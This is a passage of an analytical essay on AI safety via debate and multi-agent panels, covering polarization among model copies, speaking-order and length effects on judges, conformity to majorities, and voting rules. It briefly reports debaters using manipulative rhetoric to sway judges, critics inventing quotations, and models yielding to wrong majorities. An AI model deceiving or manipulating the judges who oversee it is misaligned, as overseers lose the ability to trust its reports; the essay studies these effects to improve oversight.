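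Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of the jury study, has argued that polarization is a general danger in like-minded groups. According to Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), he counts corroboration as a cause of polarization, alongside arguments and social comparison. People who are unsure tend to hold moderate views, and they become more confident and more extreme when others agree with them. Sunstein thinks this can cause serious blunders in governments and think tanks, on the left and the right.

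But people don't always polarize. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which randomly selected citizens discuss public policy in small groups. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of 2,601 cases, counting each group once for every issue it discussed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.022 towards the middle, even though the typical participant moved by about 0.2 in one direction or the other.

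Luskin and colleagues credit the design of these events. Organizers give everyone balanced briefing materials, assign people to groups at random, discourage public votes and don't ask the group for a decision. They collect opinions privately before and after. Because the polls share these features, the data can't show which matter most. But the results are good evidence that polarization depends on how people discuss an issue and with whom.

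### Copies and opponents

Copies of one model share a pool of arguments, so if that pool favors one side, every copy will tend to lean that way. How far discussion should then move them depends on how much their individual arguments overlap.

Suppose three copies of a model all know the same two arguments for a claim and the same argument against it. They have no new information to exchange, so they should stay 67% sure. If each mistakes the others' arguments for new ones, it will count six in favour and three against. The odds become 8 to 1, and the copies become 89% sure without having learned anything. In practice, copies write somewhat different answers to the same question, so some of the shift may be justified and some of it double counting. Repetition is a further risk, since multi-agent debate asks copies to restate their answers after reading similar ones. Brauer and colleagues observed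 the effect of repetition in people, but it may not carry over to models.

Judge-mediated debate should be less vulnerable to models pushing one another to extremes. If a developer assigns the debaters opposite sides, the judge hears arguments against a position even when both debaters would otherwise favour it. But when the debaters are copies of one model, this only helps if that model can produce a good argument for the other side. The protection is also weaker when the critic may choose its own position, as in Elasky and colleagues' version, because the critic may favour the same position as the proposer.

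### Tests on language models

The most direct test found no polarization. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 1969 experiment for groups of four simulated people, whose starting opinions were 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, averaging 1.5. Each group discussed a question until its members agreed, and then they rated it again individually. Across 24 groups using three models, the average moved by −0.09, indistinguishable from no change. In 21 groups, the final average was between 1 and 2, as one would expect if the members compromised.

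The researchers then repeated the discussions with one extra sentence in every agent's instructions. The table shows how much this sentence changed the shift. A positive number means that opinions ended further towards the positive extreme.

| What the extra sentence encouraged | Change in the shift | Speaking turns per group |
|---|---|---|
| Not holding up the group | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| Agreeing with unfamiliar arguments | +0.19 | 2.3 |
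| Saying what one really thinks | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Treating the question as one of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Caring about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |

Pressure to conform made the groups more moderate. Openness to new arguments may have made them slightly more extreme, but this effect was not statistically significant. Encouraging candour more than doubled the amount of discussion but hardly changed the groups' final opinions.

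However, this is a weak test of Burnstein and Vinokur's theory. Without an extra sentence, each group averaged only 2.5 turns, so in a typical group of four at least one agent said nothing. The agents may have shared too few arguments for the theory's mechanism to operate. The results also depended on wording, and one way of describing the agents produced a shift of −0.44.

Political debates give mixed results. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had copies of Llama 3.2 play Republicans, Democrats and people with no affiliation. Two agents from the same party rarely became more extreme when they debated only each other, which agrees with an earlier study by Taubenfeld and colleagues. In debates between two Republicans, one often abandoned its role and argued against the other. When the researchers added a neutral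 agent, the partisans' statements became stronger in three of the eight combinations of party and topic (Republicans on immigration, and Democrats on guns and abortion).

The partisans were instructed to influence the third agent, so its presence may have changed what they were trying to do. A speaker who wants to persuade an audience may use stronger language without holding a stronger opinion. Bandaru and colleagues had another small model, Mistral 7B, rate the attitude expressed in each speech, but these ratings can't distinguish stronger language from a stronger opinion. In debates with one agent from each party and a neutral one, the Republican tended to drift towards the Democrat. The researchers suspect a bias in the models. If so, giving copies different political identities didn't give them equally strong arguments.

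Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a much larger shift in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*. They put agents with fixed extreme opinions into a population of 104 and, in a simulated financial crisis, asked about panic selling, spreading rumours and similar behaviour on a seven-point scale. The population's average answer moved 2.80 points towards the extremist position with one extremist and 2.83 points with ten.

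It is hard to tell how much of this the extremists caused. The researchers measured the shift from opinions recorded before any discussion and did not run the same discussion without extremists. If extremists were responsible, ten should have more influence than one, unless a single extremist's messages had already reached nearly everyone. Talking about a financial crisis may have made the agents express more alarm even without extremists. The result also isn't group polarization in the usual sense, because some opinions crossed the scale's midpoint of 4. The average willingness to spread rumours, for example, rose from 2.6 to 6.2.

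The size of the shift also varied widely by model. In a simulated election with five extremists, the average shift was between 2.8 and 2.9 points for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The evidence that like-minded language models polarize is therefore weak. The evidence that they don't is also weak, because the best test involved very little discussion. A better test would give several copies of a model the same mild opinion, have them exchange a fixed number of arguments, and compare their private ratings with those of copies that spent as long thinking alone.

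### How yielding affects mixed and one-sided groups

A tendency to yield may explain why the simulated groups compromised. Suppose each model moves part of the way towards the group's average in every round:

new rating = old rating + c × (group average − old rating)

Here c is between 0 and 1, and a larger c means the model yields more readily. If four models start at −2, −1, 1 and 2 and c is 0.5, their ratings after one round are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Further rounds bring them all close to 0. Such yielding pulls a mixed group toward its middle, whether or not the middle is right. A question with only two possible answers has no middle, so models that yield are more likely to join the majority.

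If the same models start at 1, 2, 2 and 3, their average stays at 2. Yielding doesn't make this group more extreme, but it can't correct the group's shared lean. It also moves the model with the weakest lean from 1 to 1.5, even though that model may be the only one with a good objection.

When a dissenter gives way, losing her objection can matter more than losing her vote. In the earlier example, three people each know two arguments for a claim. Suppose only one of them also knows an argument against it, which divides the odds by 64. She thinks the claim has about a 6% chance of being true, while the other two put it at 80%. If they share everything, the six favourable arguments and the one objection cancel out, and all three end at 50%. If she gives way and shares only her favourable arguments, the group ends up 98% sure.

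Models in a group may be prone to pushing one another to extremes, since the groups in Tak and colleagues' puzzle study often failed to mention a card that only one member had chosen. An objection held by only one model would be more likely to come up in an evidence-driven debate that asked every model for arguments on both sides, even if that model later gave way.

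## Whether the last or the longest speech decides the verdict

Even when a judge hears both sides, the verdict may depend on which side speaks last or longer. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the speeches shouldn't matter. If one speech triples the odds of a claim and another divides them by three, the odds end where they began in either order. But a judge, like a debater, can give too much weight to arguments against their current view, so whoever opposes that view last has an advantage.

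### How the last speaker gains

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn described this effect in 1992 with their belief-adjustment model. In a simple version of it, a judge holds a belief between 0 and 1, and each speech closes a share w of the distance to its own side:

after a speech for the claim: new belief = old belief + w × (1 − old belief)

after a speech against it: new belief = old belief − w × old belief

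Suppose the judge starts with a belief of 0.5 that the claim is true, and each speech moves that belief halfway to 1 or halfway to 0, depending on the side it argues. A speech for the claim raises the belief to 0.75, and a speech against it then lowers it to 0.375. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The judge sides with whoever spoke last, even though the two speeches are equally strong.

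The first speech moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.75, which triples the odds. An equally strong reply should divide them by three, but in this model it divides them by five. A second speech in favour would have multiplied them by only 2.3. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast effect, in which opposing information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and supporting information raises it less. Gemma showed a similar asymmetry in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment when it couldn't see its first answer, so a judge that behaved the same way would tend to favour the last speaker.

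In this version of the model, the gap between the two orders is w², whatever the judge believed at the start. If each speech closes a tenth of the distance, the gap is one percentage point. If each closes half, it is 25 points. More rounds don't remove the gap. When the opponent of the claim always speaks second, the judge is at 0.375 after one round and 0.336 after three.

The 1993 paper *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* reports experiments that fit these predictions. When the evidence conflicted, people gave more weight to the later evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart, and it remained significant after training designed partly to help people understand the task.

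### When the first speech wins

Hogarth and Einhorn's model sometimes favours the first speaker. If the evidence is short and simple and the judge gives a single verdict at the end instead of revising a belief after every speech, the model predicts an advantage for the first speaker, because the judge takes the first item as a starting point and adjusts it once for everything else. With complex evidence, people tend to revise as they go even if nobody asks them to, which favours the last speaker. In a long series, later items have less and less effect, which favours the first speaker.

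Other psychologists divide the cases differently. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite a distinction between opinions formed as evidence arrives, which tend to favour the first information, and opinions formed afterwards from memory, which tend to favour the last. The two accounts' predictions differ for a judge who keeps a running opinion, so neither reliably predicts which speaker a debate protocol will favour.

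Experiments with legal cases have also produced both effects. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people the two sides of a lawsuit and varied the timing. When the speeches came back to back and people gave their opinion a week later, the first side had the advantage. When the speeches were a week apart and people gave their opinion immediately after the second, the second side did. With no delay, which is closest to an AI debate, order made little difference. However, Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli found in 1972 that going second was an advantage in a simulated trial.

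The order of evidence within one side's case can matter too. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence in a murder case but varied the order. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's did not, 78% of jurors voted to convict. When only the defence's evidence followed the order of events, 31% did. A debater that tells a clear story may therefore gain an advantage regardless of when it speaks.

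### The second speaker before a model judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions of morals and opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each debater spoke three times, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. In sequential debates, the second speaker won more than half the time in all six pairings of models, and in five of them by far more than chance would explain. In the sixth, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 76% of the time, so order may matter less when one debater is much stronger.

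This doesn't prove that the judge was biased, because the second speaker's arguments may have been better. Each time the second speaker spoke, it had read one more speech than its opponent had, and its opponent couldn't answer its final speech.

The way debaters got their sides could also have helped the second speaker. The first speaker chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own. It often chose the side this judge would prefer, leaving the other to the second speaker. But the real judge had no such personality. In sequential debates on the same question, it picked the same side 86% of the time on average, regardless of who was arguing. If its opinions resembled the debaters' own, first speakers would often have chosen the side it was going to reject.

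The same problem affects the study's other main finding, that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers measured those beliefs beforehand by asking each question several times and in different words. A link between belief and persuasiveness would help debate by giving honest debaters an edge, but the judge may simply have shared the models' beliefs. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it tended to rate the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Better arguments therefore don't seem to explain why debaters won more often with positions they believed. Since the questions had no right answers, the study also can't show whether speaking order made verdicts less accurate.

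In a group debate without a judge, sequential turns may favour early speakers instead. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from an online forum. When the models answered in parallel, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in no more than about 3% of cases, and the other two in 28% to 41%. When they answered one after another, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude, and speaking order strongly affected their verdicts. A model that rarely changes its verdict when answering in parallel may therefore follow others readily when it speaks after them.

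### Human judges and the first speaker

People may favour the first speaker even when they act as separate judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a short detective story. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The models took turns to set the scene, make their arguments and reply. The judges had not read the story, and they earned a bonus for choosing correctly.

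The judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Most of the debates included deliberate rhetorical manipulation, but the gap was larger in those that didn't, at 75% and 32%.

However, the study used only four stories, and speaking order never varied within a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Those first two stories may have been easier, or the innocent suspect may have looked less guilty. The sample size for this question is closer to four than to 369, and four stories are too few to even out such differences, although Liu and colleagues argue that balancing the order across stories rules them out.

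Without manipulation, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. When six models judged the same four debates, they chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. If the first speakers had simply made a better case, the models should have favoured them too. This makes it somewhat more likely that people favour whoever speaks first, but the check is rough because 24 verdicts are very few, and people and models may find different arguments convincing.

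Such a preference would also fit the belief-adjustment model, because the debates were short (roughly 600 to 850 words) and the judges gave a single verdict at the end. The first speaker also introduced the case to judges who knew nothing about it, which may have given them a story to fit the rest of the debate into.

The study mainly tested whether persuasive style could sway human judges. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a common bias in human judgement and left the other side's unchanged. They did this equally often for the true side and the false side. On average, the rewriting shifted the human judges' choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. But the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so less carefully selected rhetoric might have a smaller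 effect.

### The order in which debaters read one another

In multi-agent debate, every debater also judges the others' answers. Even when the debaters take their turns simultaneously, each model still reads the answers in some order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, rearranged the answers for groups of ten copies of the same model. Their "Truth Last" arrangement puts all the correct answers at the end. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a set of logic puzzles after one round of debate, with a majority vote among separate answers for comparison.

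| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Correct answers last | Most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 | 41.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 70.4 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8 | 76.0 | 89.6 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 |

Putting the correct answers last raised accuracy by almost 23 points for the weakest model and not at all for the strongest. This requires an answer key, so it measures the effect of order but isn't a usable method. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried putting the most common answer last, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. This helped all five models in the table, but two still did worse than a vote. It is also risky, because a popular mistake would have both the most supporters and the advantage of coming last.

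The researchers also tested whether order could outweigh numbers on a few questions. They listed 40 correct answers and then added wrong ones. About 20 wrong answers, half as many as the correct ones, were enough to change accuracy by 50%. The models in Hao and colleagues' experiments responded strongly to the size of a majority, but a smaller group seems able to outweigh a larger one if the reader sees its answers last.

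### Longer speeches

Studies of human groups have found that people who talk more tend to gain more influence, partly because listeners mistake talking for competence. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested whether models also give more influence to peers who say more. One model read answers from five peers in random order, then made a final decision. One peer had instructions to defend a wrong answer, at lengths ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs.

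On questions about social stereotypes, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by three or four points as the wrong argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points on questions that contained enough information to settle the answer. Length had little effect on the 14B model when that information was missing and the right response was to draw no conclusion. These models are old, but the result suggests that a more capable judge won't necessarily be better at resisting a long speech.

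Three paragraphs can hold more reasons than one sentence, so this experiment doesn't isolate length. Neither does the human study by Liu and colleagues, where the longer speeches included an extra argument. Those speeches gained 11.1 percentage points, but the margin of error just includes zero. Hao and colleagues came closer to testing length alone with their empty remarks. These made GPT-4o more likely to adopt a wrong answer but DeepSeek less likely. The evidence that extra words alone sway judges is therefore weaker than the evidence that extra arguments, including bad ones, sway them.

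Longer debates can also be harder for a model to follow. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025), four models ranked the arguments in a debate by strength. The researchers compared each ranking with one from a formal method that scores an argument by the strength of the arguments that support and attack it. When the prompts included worked examples, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.43 for a debate of 11 arguments and 0.33 for one of 39. The models' rankings also showed biases related to argument length and position, but better prompts reduced these biases.

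### Judges that check what they hear

A judge that can test a claim has less reason to rely on when it was made or how long it is. Elasky and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy supports this. The table shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict, and how much adding a critic changed their score. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

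| Debater and judge | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

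In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking the critic's claims. The judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's. The first pairing's gain depended partly on the prompt's wording, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two pairings are the unsuccessful ones described earlier. Elasky and colleagues conclude from the contrast that debate helps only when the critic is more accurate than the judge and the judge checks its claims, though these pairings can't show the effect of each condition separately.

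Extra text doesn't seem to explain the gains. On the programming problems, giving the judge speeches from two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap with debate.

The last speeches hardly mattered either. Removing all the rebuttals in the three successful pairings left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged, and the judges' scores did not measurably change. If judges had been basing their verdicts on the final speech, removing it should have changed many more of them.

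But these conditions were favourable, because the judge could see the whole problem, the critic was free to agree, and nobody had trained the debaters to win. Rebuttals may waste computation when the judge checks for itself, but they may be a useful safeguard when it can't, as with the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Remedies

Simultaneous turns remove the second speaker's extra reply. The judge still reads one speech before the other, but a developer can reverse their order because neither speech responds to the other in the same round. Carro and colleagues did this in their simultaneous debates. Reversing the speeches in a sequential debate would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the developer has to run the debate again with the other side opening. However, simultaneous turns prevent either side from answering the other's final speech.

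Judging a debate in both speaking orders can reveal a verdict that depends on order, and sometimes correct it. Suppose that in the belief-adjustment model, the true side's speech closes 60% of the distance between the judge's current belief and certainty in that side, and the false side's speech closes 40% of the distance to certainty in its own. If the judge starts with a belief of 0.5 in the true side, it ends at 0.48 when the true side speaks first and at 0.72 when it speaks last. The first verdict is wrong, but the two beliefs average 0.60, which favours the true side. If the judge gives only verdicts, the two will disagree, and the developer can treat the case as undecided.

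A model can judge each order without any memory of the other, but a person would remember the first, so human debates would need separate judges for each order. Balancing the order also doesn't make a poor judge more accurate. People were right in about 52% of Liu and colleagues' debates, so removing any advantage from speaking order would have left their verdicts little better than chance. When one debater proposes a solution and the other criticises it, the proposer has to speak first, so the developer can only vary who speaks last.

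Length limits are easy to enforce. Carro and colleagues told debaters to use no more than about 200 words per turn, and Kenton and colleagues needed even tighter caps to stop critics from dominating in training. An equal limit prevents either side from winning just by saying more, but it can hurt the side with more to explain. Exposing a false step in arithmetic may take one line, while showing why a plausible experiment is misleading may take several paragraphs. A sensible limit would depend on the task and allow the judge to ask for more detail on a disputed point.

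Checking quotations addresses a different weakness. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story the judge could not read, and a program marked any quotation that matched the text. Such a check would catch invented quotations like those some critics used in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but it wouldn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion. Liu and colleagues told both sides to use only facts from the story, so the check would probably have rejected little, yet the judges still did barely better than chance.

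In one story, someone steals a diamond necklace at a party. The thief's pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, while an innocent guest has suspiciously large coat pockets. Of the judges who explained their verdict, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. But in another story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, so a rule favouring such evidence wouldn't always help.

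Alerting judges to rhetoric is also unlikely to be enough. People who correctly identified the side that used it were less likely to choose that side (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Almost half of those who saw an unmanipulated debate also reported noticing bias. Asking the judge to test the disputed claim is more promising where a test exists. For example, a judge can run a program on the input that a critic says will break it, and the result doesn't depend on who spoke last.

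## Which panel and voting rules protect a correct minority

A panel of judges should be harder to mislead than a single judge, but only if a member who is right can hold out against the others. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how well people resist this kind of pressure. Each participant had to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Several other people, who were working for Asch, answered first and on most trials all gave the same wrong answer. The correct line was easy to see, but participants went along with the group in 37% of trials on average, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

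Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) note in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* that people conform significantly less when even one other person gives the correct answer, and that the pressure to conform stops growing after about three or four opponents. Having one ally may therefore help a dissenter more than facing five opponents instead of ten.

A voting rule can protect a correct minority by keeping its answer on record or by giving it a chance to win. A simple majority vote without discussion only keeps the answer on record. If two of three jurors are wrong, the correct answer loses whether or not the third juror abandons it.

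### Majority pressure on language models

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted Asch's method for 11 models. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require careful reasoning. Each model answered alone and, in separate runs, after six simulated peers had all given the same answer. In some of the runs with peers, the model also saw five earlier rounds in which the peers had always been right or always been wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model got right alone but wrong after seeing the peers' answers.

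| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Wrong peers who had been right before | Right peers who had been wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

The last column shows distrust instead of conformity. The peers gave the right answer, but the models moved away from it even though they had reached it on their own, apparently because of the peers' poor record. A juror that has been wrong before may therefore struggle to persuade the others when it is right.

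An ally did not always help. When one of the six peers disagreed with the rest, Llama3-70B gave in much less often, but Qwen2-72B gave in more often, up from about 30% to 40% of the time. This may not be a fair test, because in the version where peers had earned the model's trust, the dissenter was the one who had been wrong in the earlier rounds. Bellina and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which models compared colours and the peers had no track record. When a fifth of the peers gave the right answer, Qwen2.5 32B conformed far less, and when half did, it hardly conformed at all.

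Asking a model whether it conformed isn't a reliable check. When Weng and colleagues did so, Llama3-70B gave answers acknowledging the influence in 63% of the cases they examined, compared with 3% for Qwen2-72B.

Newer models still follow majorities, but mainly when they already find the majority's answer plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between words after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the one it liked less. With ten participants, models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes written it themselves, 30 points more often if they had never written it but its meaning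 was similar, and no more often if its meaning was very different. Most of the effect was present with five participants.

Several words can fit a blank, so many of these switches weren't mistakes. But the pattern suggests that a correct minority is most at risk when the majority has made a tempting error, which is also when dissent is most useful.

Some tests find almost no conformity. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), two Llama models followed a unanimous wrong majority in less than 1% of trials, and gpt-oss-120B followed the majority only when the prompt named Asch's experiment. Some of the conformity in other studies may therefore come from models recognising a famous experiment and acting out its result.

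### Following a majority when nothing is at stake

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a study that later appeared in *Science Advances*, removed right and wrong altogether. They gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose again. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed an S-shaped curve:

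P(first opinion) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 3.75, a value that described GPT-4 Turbo well, the next agent adopts the majority opinion 82% of the time when the majority is 60%, and 99% of the time when it is 80%. More advanced models tended to follow the majority more strongly. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

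Following the majority is a sensible way to agree on something arbitrary, so these agents were not capitulating. The trouble starts when the same habit operates on questions where the model has a view. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opposing opinions and added a term h for the model's own leaning:

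P(first opinion) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Suppose β is 3 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 77% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 3% of the time, so the group keeps the second opinion even though every member leans toward the first. With Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The agents saw positions without arguments, and the questions were matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show how often a good argument would get a stuck group to switch.

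### Debate before human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied panels on questions with correct answers. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in simultaneous turns. The 507 human judges each saw one debate or consultancy session. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also be wrong about how governments regulated them.

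The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts at each stage.

| Who decided | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| People voting | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| People voting, weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| People who then discussed the case | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| A person who then discussed it with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

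The gains in the first three rows were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each), but those in the last two were not. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate's advantage is smaller than the 16-point gain for single judges, because those judges happened to start well below chance. Their final accuracy was about nine points above that of the consultancy group.

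Voting raised scores more than discussion did, but the final scores of 62.5%, 65.3% and 62.2% are close. The first two count group decisions, while the third counts individuals. The voting figures also come from combining the verdicts of people in the other experiments, not from separate groups. In the fourth row, which gives the clearest comparison, reading the debate seems to have helped people, but discussing it afterwards for up to ten minutes added nothing.

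### Debate before model judges

Single-model judges gave mixed results. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Gemma 3 4B fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not significant (p = 0.068). Most of these models already knew many of the answers and had little to gain. When the researchers instead assigned beliefs, half of them false, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose significantly from 50.3% to 60.1%, as did GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. The claim about weaker models in the paper's title is therefore too broad.

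In most of their panel experiments, Carro and colleagues used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, split two to one or four to three. The majority began with the true belief in half the panels. After reading a debate, the copies either voted or discussed the case for three rounds.

With three copies, voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% and weighted voting raised it from 52.5% to 55.3%, but neither gain was significant. Discussion that didn't require agreement left accuracy at about 50%. When the copies had to reach consensus, accuracy fell significantly, from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion (p = 0.022), and final accuracy was significantly lower than with each of the other three methods. The drop came from panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

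Forced consensus also put much more pressure on the minority. Without it, 25% of minority members changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of majority members. With it, the figures were 54% and 5%. The gap between minority and majority was significant in both cases, but Carro and colleagues report no test of the rise from 25% to 54%.

Discussion helped some jurors with false beliefs. In panels of three copies, their accuracy rose from 4% to 15%, but the accuracy of jurors with true beliefs fell from 97% to 85%, so the panels gained nothing overall.

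### Which minority gives way

If discussion favoured the truth, wrong minorities should switch more often than correct ones. The table shows the percentage of minority members who switched in each kind of panel.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Three varied judges | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
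| Seven varied judges | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they were slightly more confident. This pattern reversed in varied panels, but the reversal was statistically significant only with seven judges (p < 0.001), not with three (p = 0.21). The pattern in uniform panels is also uncertain, because it wasn't significant after adjusting for each side's confidence (p = 0.22).

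Discussion improved the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of the same judge fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Only the improvement was statistically significant, but the difference between the two changes was also significant. This is some of the best evidence for discussion among models. But the varied judges differed in both demographic persona and underlying model, so either could explain the improvement. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting with varied panels, which might have done just as well.

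Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the reasons were strong enough. A judge with a false belief may therefore have kept it because it was playing a role, as the jurors in Ersoz's simulation seem to have done.

### Why more jurors may not help

Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any method Carro and colleagues compared. The jury theorem predicts an improvement only if jurors err independently. The usual measure of how far they fall short is the effective number of independent voters:

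effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of jurors and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the jurors err independently, r is 0 and the panel counts as n independent jurors. If they always err on the same questions, r is 1 and the panel counts as one juror. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated votes.

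Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an r of 0.391 for nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The effective number of voters is then 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. A hundred such judges would count as 2.5 voters, and adding more could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Other measurements vary with the panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled the same model several times. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges that pick the better of two replies. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel for checking product information in online shops.

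| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
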